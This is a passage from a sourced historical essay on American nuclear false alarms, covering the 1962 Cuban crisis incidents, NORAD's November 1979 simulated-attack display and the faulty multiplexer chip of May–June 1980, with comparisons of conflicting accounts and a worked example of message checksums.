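The popular claim that a bear nearly started a world war is too strong under either set of guesses. But the totals differ by a factor of 125, even though no single guess differs between the columns by more than a factor of five. The worried column may also be more realistic in a crisis, because the belief that war has begun makes several of the conditions more likely at once.

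A nuclear explosion over the United States needed only the first four conditions, so its probability was 1 in 4,000 on the calmer guess and 1 in 160 on the worried one. The F-106's rocket had a yield of about 1.5 kilotons. In the Army study described earlier, the accepted limit for all weapons of that class together was one accidental explosion in 125 years of peace. By that standard, the risk in this one night would equal the risk accepted over about 11 days on the calmer guess, or over most of a year on the worried one.

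### The U-2 over Siberia

On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, with orders to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace. He had to navigate by the stars so far north, and the northern lights made them hard to read. He strayed about 300 miles into Soviet territory over the Chukotka peninsula, and Soviet MiG fighters took off to intercept him.

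American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to escort Maultsby home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, each with a yield of about a quarter of a kiloton, and a pilot could arm and fire his missile by himself. If the F-102s had met the Soviet MiGs, an American pilot defending the U-2 or himself might have used a nuclear weapon near the Soviet border, on a day when Soviet forces had already shot down another U-2 over Cuba. The only safeguard against the flight was the order to keep 100 miles away, and one navigational error had made it ineffective. The MiGs could not climb as high as the U-2, and Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska before the fighters could meet.

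Kennedy learned of this incident the same day. Khrushchev complained about it in his letter of 28 October, asking what would have happened if his officers had taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber. Neither leader mentioned the American fighters' weapons in his messages, and those weapons stayed secret for many years.

### A missile from Cuba on the Moorestown radar

The BMEWS radars faced north, so the Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars, in New Jersey, Georgia and Texas, south to watch Cuba. Their reports mattered because Kennedy had announced on 22 October that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full. One veteran of the network remembered a colonel at every scope with an open line to NORAD, and believed that a sighting would lead to an order to fire American missiles.

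On the morning of 28 October, the operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, they expected the impact at 9:02. In Sagan's account, as Connor reported it, the mistake became clear only when no explosion occurred. An operator had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba. *Attack on Tampa* adds that a satellite appeared on the instruments while the tape was playing, so the operators saw a real object together with simulated launch data.

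Later summaries of Sagan's research identify two missing safeguards. The other radars that should have covered the same area were not working at the time, so NORAD had no second sensor to check what Moorestown had seen. The office that normally told Moorestown when satellites would pass overhead had been busy with other crisis work and had not sent the routine notice that would have explained the sighting. Later the same day, another unidentified track, over Georgia, also turned out to be a satellite.

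The short flight time limited the danger. The warning came within minutes of the predicted impact, so officers had almost no time to act on it and soon saw that it was false. A false report of many missiles from the Soviet Union would have left more time to retaliate before officers could see that it was false. NORAD faced such a report in November 1979, when test data again looked like an attack.

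### Whether restraint was enough

Blyth draws a calmer conclusion from the same weeks. He told a television producer that NORAD "didn't exactly do a whole lot" in the crisis, and he finds mostly logistics in his predecessors' files. He counts 155 interceptors at 20 bases, slightly different from Air Defense Command's own figures. For over a month, crews kept hundreds of fighters ready to take off in five minutes, some from fields without heating, and no pilot fired a shot. McMullen and colleagues likewise judged the safety record at the Midwest dispersal fields to be excellent. Air Force inspectors who visited in November found no faults in how crews there handled weapons.

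The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that designers build nuclear systems so that several things must fail before disaster, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. In October 1962, officers made several of the checks that were needed. Officers at the headquarters in the Northwest questioned their order, someone recalled the F-106s, and NORAD did not start a war over the false warning about Tampa. Kennedy also held back from a military response when Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba.

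Sagan argues that leaders can restrain only what they know about. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he observed that senior leaders in Washington were closely following the state of the Soviet missiles in Cuba while an American missile took off from Vandenberg, California, without their knowledge. At Malmstrom, officers had substituted their own judgement for a safeguard, and the altered evidence then made it harder for their superiors to discover and correct this. In a 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan named this kind of self-protection as one reason nuclear organisations learn little from near-accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that each failure leaves fewer safety measures in place, and that the pressure of a crisis can erode the rest.

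The incidents mostly support his view. People caught the errors at Duluth and Moorestown, and defenders of the system can fairly count that in its favour. But at Vandenberg nobody noticed an error, and over Siberia the U-2's altitude did more than anyone's caution to keep the fighters apart.

### What stayed secret

According to the National Security Archive, the false warnings of 1962 were virtually unknown for many years, and Sagan's book appeared 31 years after them. SAC's historians wrote an account in 1963 and classified it top secret. When the Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, the Air Force took more than 13 years to respond and another five to deal with an appeal. The Air Force released the document early in 2008, with passages still removed. Burr notes that the history is detailed but omits Maultsby's flight.

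Because so much of the record was closed for so long, some newer stories are hard to check. The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) reported veteran John Bordne's claim that Captain William Bassett prevented a mistaken nuclear launch on 28 October 1962. The claim depends largely on Bordne's memory and remains unconfirmed.

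## 9 November 1979: a simulated attack appears on live screens

In 1962 the operators at Moorestown mistook a test tape for a single missile. Seventeen years later, test data at NORAD's headquarters showed a full-scale Soviet attack, and the false warning reached all four main American command posts. By then the United States had the infrared satellites it had lacked in 1962. They detected no launches, which helped to end the episode within minutes.

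### From the first alarm to the all-clear

NORAD was using its 427M computers in Cheyenne Mountain to simulate a mass missile attack. On 9 November 1979 some of the simulated data passed into the live warning display. The system was designed to forward any warning automatically, so it sent this one to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate command centre, and posts in Canada and Britain. The screens showed about 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020. More than 200 of them appeared to be SLBMs, which could arrive first.

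Earlier false warnings had been odd or fragmentary, but this one convincingly matched the pattern of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a threat assessment conference, the second of the three levels. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten took off. The President's flying command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the President or the Secretary of Defense aboard.

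In a report that Odom forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers found the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and that the radars showed no submarine missiles. Satellite data went directly to each command post, so the officers did not depend on NORAD's computers for it. The conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

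Other accounts put the delay at eight minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to become confident that no attack was under way. Brown may have counted the time until the conference's verdict, and the Air Force the time until NORAD's own formal assessment. A headline on the Archive's 2020 collection says NORAD concluded that an attack *was* under way, but it seems to be missing the word "no". Either delay was a large part of an SLBM's flight time of 15 minutes or less.

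All four command posts were displaying the output of one computer system, so their agreement confirmed nothing, although the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that it made the warning look like more than a local glitch. In the earlier hypothetical example of two sensors, a warning from one raised the chance of a real attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Three more screens copying that warning would not change the chance, but if the second sensor was working and detected nothing, it would fall back to 1 in 100,000. In 1979, neither the satellites nor the radars detected an attack, and the officers knew that both were working. In 1962, by contrast, the radars that should have checked Moorestown's report were out of service.

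### Why "the wrong tape" misleads

Newspapers reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live system by mistake. Forty years later, UPI (2019) repeated a version of this story, in which computers had treated a launch drill as a real attack. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD's staff were running the simulation on purpose to test the computers, but its output accidentally reached the warning display. The tape story suggests that a more careful operator would have prevented the failure.

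General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, had a board investigate the incident much as the Air Force investigates a plane crash. The board traced the failure to a device called the Message Generator Recorder but could not reproduce it. The board made its last attempt on 14 February 1980, and a month later Hartinger wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that the cause might have been "human error, computer error or a combination of both" (National Security Archive). He did not explain in the letter why the tests failed to reproduce the fault. Such faults often depend on the state of the machines and on what several people were doing at the time, and investigators rarely know either in full.

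The board could at least see how this had been possible. Hartinger's letter shows that in March 1980 the 427M system had still not reached "initial operational capability", the military's term for being ready for service. NORAD was still developing the system's software on the computers that the country already relied on for warning. The simulated attack also had to look real for the test to be useful, so nothing on the screen distinguished it from a real attack once the data reached the live system. Brown conceded that the staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately recognise the display as false.

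NORAD had known about this weakness. Senator Gary Hart visited after the incident and asked why anyone had allowed development testing on the 427M computers. His briefers replied that NORAD had recommended a separate computer for tests, but the request had been refused for "lack of funds". In the message reporting the visit, they wrote that they had avoided discussing how the 427M computers connected to the Pentagon's worldwide command network. The National Security Archive suggests they may have been cautious because of doubts about whether the network could handle NORAD's work.

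Brown told Carter that NORAD had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding staff to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. This safeguard depended on staff obeying the rule every time. In his letter, Hartinger described a sturdier safeguard, an off-line test facility separate from Cheyenne Mountain. By June 1980, a White House fact sheet reported that NORAD was moving all its testing and corrective work to a separate computer system (National Security Archive).

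Physical separation had the advantage of working even if nobody knew how the data had crossed over. If the test machine has no connection to the warning system, neither a wrong command nor a faulty device can send test data to it. GAO also expected NORAD's changes to prevent a second accident of this kind. But the changes dealt only with test data, and seven months later a faulty chip sent false missile counts to the same command posts.

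### How far the alert went

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any American nuclear force to a higher state of alert. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing the NATO allies, likewise said that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step towards an advanced alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, later wrote that commanders put missile crews on heightened alert and sent bomber crews to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that the bomber and missile forces went on "full alert".

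There are good reasons to believe Brown's version. He wrote it in a top-secret report to the President within two weeks of the event, and he admitted the embarrassing launches of the fighters and the command post. Later writers might also have confused this incident with those of June 1980, when SAC's crews certainly did start their engines. But the State Department telegram adds little support, because the department got its facts from the Pentagon.

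SAC's own rules suggest otherwise, since its duty officer was still supposed to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. If Brown was right, that officer either held back or saw the anomalies quickly enough to decide that the rule did not apply. Crews may also have gone to their aircraft without Brown counting this as "activating" them. The documents don't show which of these happened. The accounts disagree about crews on the ground, but none of them describes a nuclear bomber taking off.

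The telegram to the allies wrongly said that the interceptors had taken off because of an earlier alert. Sagan found that there had been none. The telegram also said that none of the fighters carried nuclear weapons and that controllers recalled them within minutes. If the fighters carried no nuclear weapons, the incident was very different from the Duluth alarm of October 1962, when the fighters that nearly took off were carrying nuclear rockets.

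NORAD's briefers told Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. This is hard to reconcile with the launch of ten fighters, unless the procedures required the launch before anyone's judgement could affect it. Brown seems to have recognised this problem, because he promised to review the rules for launching both the fighters and the command aircraft.

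### The call to Brzezinski

Many accounts of the false warning describe telephone calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and included it in his memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling the President, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

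Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated it to that month. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, but an article nearly identical to his, Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dates it to 9 November 1979.

Gates's details can be compared with the times of the two incidents. Chronologies of nuclear accidents usually put the November warning at 8:50 a.m., while Hart and Goldwater put the first false display of 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

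| Gates's account | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Three in the morning | Usually given as 8:50 a.m. | About 2:26 a.m. |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | About 1,400 | 2, then 200 |
| Exercise tapes in the computer | A test scenario | A faulty chip |
| Other warning systems showed nothing | Yes | Yes |

The hour is the strongest evidence, and it points to June. Only the tape explanation points to November, and either man could easily have misremembered the cause, since the newspapers had made the tape story famous. The missile numbers match neither date. A total of 2,200 looks like an error caused by the chip, which replaced zeros with twos at random, but a total of 250 does not.

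The story itself is also open to doubt. The Archive's 2020 collection quotes Odom on the conference call of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." He was therefore on the line that night, but if he was writing to Brzezinski, the remark is strange if he had also woken him that night with news of a Soviet attack. Neither Brown's report on the November incident nor the White House fact sheet on the June one mentions a call to Brzezinski.

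Odom had faced a similar false alarm shortly before the November warning. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought him into a threat assessment conference because a West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body in a low, decaying orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

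In his memorandum later that day, Odom noted that the duty officer should technically have opened a "NUCFLASH" call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers had considered doing so. Brzezinski therefore evidently read about that alarm after it was over, and Odom's description of those minutes may have influenced Brzezinski's later memory of another night. If the three calls did take place, the most likely date is 3 June 1980. The evidence for them is Brzezinski's recollection, as Gates retold it.

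### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, responded with an oral message. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered it to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on 13 November (14 November in some American records). Vance (1979) passed it to Carter as the sixth and last item in his evening report. The earlier items included the hostages in Iran, a suspected nuclear explosion in the South Atlantic and military medical teams for Nicaragua.

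Brezhnev accepted that the error had been unforeseen, but he called a false signal of nuclear attack "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow one. He wanted such errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent", a standard that no warning system as sensitive as the American one could meet.

His other complaint was harder to answer. He had read that nobody told the President or the Secretary of Defense, and he concluded that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge. American procedures did work roughly this way. The President joined only at the third level of conference, which the officers never reached. That spared him many calls about false alarms, but it also meant that American forces could start moving, where Soviet sensors could detect them, before he knew there was a problem.

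Officials in Washington argued mostly about Brezhnev's motives. NATO's ministers were to decide in December whether to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS was soon repeating Brezhnev's points in public. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp answer. The Pentagon thought a draft reply by Gates was much too soft. In its own draft, it called Brezhnev's assertions "inaccurate and unacceptable" and told him that raising the incident did not serve peace or strategic stability.

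Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, at first saw no need to reply to the Soviets. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside that argument in the margin of Odom's memorandum, though the National Security Archive says that Brzezinski and the Pentagon later took charge of the reply. On 16 November Shulman set out his objections in a memorandum to Vance, which the Archive has since published. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them. He thought it unwise to look for hidden purposes in the Soviet question, and asked whether Americans would not worry if they learned that a Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air.

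Shulman called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why the government had to be "so gratuitously snotty". He suggested telling Brezhnev instead that his concern was understandable, that the press reports were incomplete and that American safeguards had worked. Shulman also noticed that the standing procedure for an all-out attack did not include telling the Secretary of State.

Brown gave Carter the official view a few days later. He said the incident caused him "real concern" and admitted that the 427M system still had bugs. But he found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden the computers and the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". In his covering note, Brzezinski told Carter that the system had been vindicated.

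Brown had good evidence for what he said about that morning, since officers had found the error quickly, under great pressure, by the method the designers had intended. Shulman was worried about how often they would have to do it again, and one success could not show how often that would be. Brown also could not yet explain how the test data had reached the live screens, because NORAD was still investigating. The investigators never found out exactly how it happened.

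Vance approved the sharp reply by mistake and, although he reportedly disliked it, did not want to reopen the question. An official from the State Department's European bureau handed it to a Soviet diplomat on 4 December. It kept the phrase "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American strategic forces were under "reliable control", but did not address Brezhnev's demand that there be no errors. On 19 December the Soviet embassy answered that the reply was not satisfactory and that Moscow had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to seek a polemic.

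## May and June 1980: a faulty chip reports missiles that do not exist

After November 1979 NORAD tried to keep test data off the live screens, but in March 1980 test data got through twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a computer at a new Pave Paws radar site on the West Coast treated a simulated missile as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrong, which sent out test data as real. A general was monitoring each test, and officers dismissed the data in a missile display conference before any forces moved. NORAD's separate test computer could not have prevented either error, because both began at the sensor sites.

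The next three false warnings came from a failing part in the equipment that carried NORAD's messages to the other command posts. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the screen at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the false displays to President Carter ten days later in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The public did not learn of the incident until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

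### The night of 3 June

The fault returned six days later, before NORAD had found the cause. Most of the times below come from Brown's memorandum and a NORAD chronology by Budura (1980) in *3/6 June False Indications*. They are counted from the first false display at SAC, which Hart and Goldwater put at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

| Minutes after the first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 SLBMs and, 18 seconds later, many more. Brown gives the new total as 200 |
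| 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs, apparently from the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference. Soon his screen shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| About 15 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 18 | The false displays stop |
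| About 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| About 28 | NORAD gives its formal answer that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater's account, NORAD had told SAC much earlier that it had no sign of any launch. SAC officers had telephoned NORAD as soon as the number of missiles on the display rose. SAC's duty officer alerted the crews despite NORAD's reply. The display then cleared, NORAD again found nothing from the satellites or radars, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard. All this happened before the 2,020 ICBMs appeared. Brown's memorandum mentions neither the telephone call nor the order to shut down.

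The accounts also differ on what other forces did. A Defense Department fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection says the President's flying command post taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base, then stopped because the SLBMs had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. The fact sheet gives no time, but the aircraft probably moved after the twelfth minute, when, by Brown's account, the Pentagon's screen first showed threatening missiles. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, adds that missile launch crews were told to stand by, and places the disputed call to Brzezinski on this night. Neither Brown nor the senators mention that missile crews were alerted.

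In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a briefing for the Secretary of State, Bartholomew (1980) wrote that each June alarm lasted about three minutes. Brown later estimated that officers took roughly that long to recognise the error. The alert of 3 June lasted 33 minutes.

The incident lasted so long partly because the command posts' screens showed different things. For the first 12 minutes only SAC's screen showed an attack, so the duty officer at the Pentagon had no reason of his own to open a conference. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. Officers there could tell SAC that there was no attack, but they could not see or explain what was on SAC's screen, so each new display again raised the question of whether an attack was under way.

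The last part of the delay came from the procedures. When the Pentagon's duty officer opened the threat assessment conference, staff at every post already believed the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that he opened it "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this level of conference also triggered protective steps. About eight minutes after the last false display, the Pacific Command launched its flying command post because a conference had opened, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. The senators place its takeoff after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, while Budura places it shortly before the commander's formal answer. NORAD gave several negative answers that night, which may explain the difference.

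### The fault returns on 6 June

NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, while the other command posts were still receiving NORAD's messages. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Hart and Goldwater put the first display at 3:38 p.m., and Budura puts it about 11 minutes later, if he was using Greenwich time.

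Officers dealt with this warning much faster. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference after two minutes instead of 14, NORAD gave its formal answer a minute and a half later, and the conference closed at the fourth minute. The posts had kept a telephone line permanently open since 3 June, an arrangement called Voice Tell, which probably helped. NORAD had also installed software to recognise and block the error, but it failed to stop the false data.

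SAC nevertheless sounded its alarm again at the second minute, and its crews again ran to their aircraft and started engines. False numbers kept appearing for ten minutes after the conference closed, and SAC ended its alert at the seventeenth minute. The crews did not taxi, and the President's flying command post stayed where it was.

In the Department of Defense memorandum, Brown described the events of 6 June only as a recurrence of the error and did not tell Carter that NORAD had been trying to reproduce it. The senators reported this but did not ask why NORAD was looking for the fault on lines that could send bomber crews to their aircraft, or why SAC's duty officer reacted as if the display were still credible.

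### How a line check became an attack

NORAD's main computers worked correctly throughout. The fault was in a multiplexer, a small computer that formatted their results as messages and sent them to the other command posts. It also sent the line checks, which were attack reports with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of these zeros with twos, in random parts of the messages and to random command posts.

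The message design made this small fault dangerous, because a single wrong digit was enough to turn a line check into a report of an attack. The National Security Archive notes that the Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the 46-cent chip.

Engineers can protect a message against changes of this kind by adding a check number calculated from the message. Suppose a message has six digits, three for SLBMs and three for ICBMs, and the sender appends the remainder after dividing the six-digit number by 97. For 000000, the remainder is 00. The receiver does the same division and rejects the message if the remainders do not match.

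| What happens | Missile digits received | Check number received | Receiver's own result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 000000 | 00 | 00 | Accepted |
| A zero becomes a 2 after the sender calculates the check | 000200 | 00 | 06 | Rejected |
| A zero becomes a 2 before the sender calculates the check | 000200 | 06 | 06 | Accepted |

In the second case, 97 goes into 200 twice and leaves 6, so the receiver detects that something has changed. Changing a single digit always changes the remainder, though about one in 97 random changes to several digits would go undetected. In the third case, the sender has calculated a correct check for a false message. The receiver can confirm only that the message has not changed since the calculation.

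For this reason, a check had to start at the main computers and cover the whole path to catch the June fault. One that began after the multiplexer had assembled the message would have missed it. Hart and Goldwater list a "cyclic redundancy check", which applies a similar division to binary digits, among the improvements NORAD made afterwards. They describe it as an extension of end-to-end checking, so NORAD presumably had some checks already. GAO concluded that the checks on outgoing warning messages had been insufficient. Even the improved check would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, because those data were already false when they entered the warning system.

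### What the chip did and did not explain

Twos and zeros account for most of the missile counts displayed (2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020), but not obviously for the 9,000 shown on 28 May or the 6 shown on 6 June.

The way computers store digits may explain why the error was usually a 2. In the common four-bit code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. The suspect chip, a standard part numbered 74175, stores four bits. But one wrong bit would not turn a 0 into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001), which each differ from 0 in two bits. The screens may instead have added several parts of a message together. Three twos would then make 6, but a total of 9,000 would need at least five false numbers, such as four of 2,200 and one of 200. None of the published documents settles this.

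The direct evidence against the chip was also weaker than press accounts suggested. Four laboratories and companies examined tarnish on the chip's pins or the surrounding parts, and all four ruled it out as the cause. One of them, Ford Aerospace, still concluded that the chip had caused the June events. According to the National Security Archive, Brown reported on 12 July that NORAD's testers could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. In a later document quoted by Wright, the Pentagon explained that the chip "simply wore out".

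An intermittent fault can easily disappear during testing. The investigators had strong evidence that the fault was in the multiplexer, because all three incidents happened while the same multiplexer channel was in use, and only the posts downstream saw missiles while NORAD's own screen stayed clear. They had weaker evidence about which part of it had failed, which is one reason NORAD needed protection that did not depend on having found the right chip.

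### Repairs

NORAD first stopped using the multiplexer and switched to its backup computer, which had completely different hardware and software, so the same fault could not occur there. But the switch left NORAD's officers without some of the displays that helped them assess an attack in detail.

NORAD then made several permanent changes. It gave the line checks their own format, with no space for numbers of missiles, and installed an alarm that sounded in its command post if a real warning went out. It also added its first screen showing what the other posts were receiving. Programs now compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. GAO reported that NORAD's commander personally released all outgoing warnings from then on, which gave him a chance to stop a false one but would also delay a real one.

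SAC dropped its rule of alerting the bombers on any indication of attack. Its duty officer would first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, at least in most conditions. Budura describes SAC waiting either for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for direct data to support it. The direct data mattered because an attack might destroy NORAD or cut its communication lines before it could answer.

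In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen reported that the Joint Staff had sent a message clarifying the new procedures on 12 June and held a conference call the next day to make sure every command understood them. The government declassified his memorandum in January 2025 but still withheld the passage on what the call had made clear.

Brown also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the data as false on 3 June, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. This is the always/never dilemma again, since every extra check SAC made before alerting the bombers used up time the bombers would need to escape.

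### How often the command posts had to confer

To judge how unusual June had been, Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences called since the beginning of 1979.

| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |
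| Total | 3,703 | 147 | 4 | 0 |

The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* gives slightly different totals of 148 possible threats and five threat assessment conferences. GAO also counted five because it included 6 June, which was probably a mistake. Brown, Budura and the senators all describe only the lowest level of conference that afternoon, which agrees with the White House memorandum of the same day. The same passage of GAO's report wrongly attributes the March 1980 warning to the radar behind the October 1979 one.

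Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in the first half of 1980. The senators do not explain the increase. Officers also held routine conferences when someone changed the position or settings of a sensor, so the increase does not mean that the system's errors tripled. Conferences on possible threats, which are more informative, rose from about three to more than five every two weeks.

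In two of the four threat assessment conferences, sensors had detected real objects and officers had to work out what they were. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles in a training exercise. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, were caused by NORAD's own computers and communications, and no object had been detected.

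So faults in NORAD's own equipment caused half of the conferences at the second level, although NORAD thought such faults happened only two or three times a year. Sensors produced possible threats about twice a week, and almost all of these went no further. This may be partly because officers had daily practice with odd signals from sensors but much less with a screen that suddenly showed hundreds of missiles. The comparison is rough because it relies on only two cases and NORAD had kept no log of computer faults before June. Staff might easily have forgotten a fault as short as the one on 28 May, which lasted six seconds.

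The March test errors suggest that the count of routine conferences is also slightly inconsistent. The senators wrote that all 3,703 resulted from something the sensors had picked up or from changes to the sensors, but on 5 and 6 March NORAD opened missile display conferences because of simulated data. The senators may have counted those two among the 147 possible threats.

### Who was responsible for the computers

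Hart and Goldwater found no sign that poor management had caused the June warnings, but they thought it would eventually cause trouble. As the threat from Soviet bombers declined in the 1970s, the American air defence command shrank, partly under pressure from Congress. The Air Force gave the warning sensors to SAC and the communications equipment to another command, while a fourth organisation developed new systems. NORAD's commander still had to decide whether an attack was under way, using equipment that others managed. The senators wanted one commander to control these resources.

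The senators also blamed the rules for buying computers. The Air Force had to follow the same procedures for missile warning as for payroll and leave records, and a typical improvement took five to seven years. NORAD had conceived its system in 1968 but did not bring it into use until 1979. By contrast, officials took less than two months to approve the separate test facility after the false alarm of November 1979. The senators recommended exempting warning computers from the normal rules.

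GAO disagreed about the rules. Its auditors found that NORAD had completed the buying stage for the 427M system in the normal time, 34 months, and that the delay came afterwards. NORAD's typical computer project took 64 months from start to finish, but the 427M was expected to take 155. The Air Force's inspector general put the excess cost at $80 million to $100 million.

According to GAO, the main causes were divided management and a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to require NORAD to use standard military computers. These computers lacked the capacity for NORAD's work and were not designed to process data in real time. NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning, and it spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, making the standard programs do work they were not written for. Eight contractors worked on the system under four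 contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

Jack Brooks, the congressman who asked GAO for this report, had a reason to want the law on computer purchases cleared of blame, because it was named after him. GAO's timetable still supports its conclusion, because the extra years came after the purchase. Neither dispute bears directly on the June fault. Faster procurement might have replaced the multiplexer sooner, but a new one could also have failed, and changing a single zero to another digit would still have reported an attack.

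In 1981, GAO expected the changes to prevent a repeat of the June 1980 false alarms, and NORAD planned to have a new warning system working by 1988. GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that false events "have not stopped", though NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier ones. NORAD's computers and those at the other commands still did not process data identically. The protected power supply that GAO had called urgent was not yet in place, and the new equipment would not be ready before 1992. GAO also found no evidence that Congress was receiving the quarterly progress reports it had recommended.

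### Whether people were a sufficient safeguard

On 7 June Brown wrote to Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation "very serious". He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested answers to public questions. He wrote that the automatic parts of the system might mislead from time to time, but that human safeguards would "catch all false alerts no matter how they are generated", and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

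Hart and Goldwater reached much the same verdict, writing that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in a decision to retaliate. The events support this limited claim. Within minutes the officers had good evidence that there was no attack, nobody brought in the President, and SAC's bombers never left their parking places.

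But the officers had three reasons to disbelieve the displays, according to the senators. The sensors had detected no attack, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons depended on the kind of fault. If the fault had sent the same plausible attack to every screen, as in November 1979, only the first reason would have remained. These incidents therefore did not justify Brown's word "all", and a month later he warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

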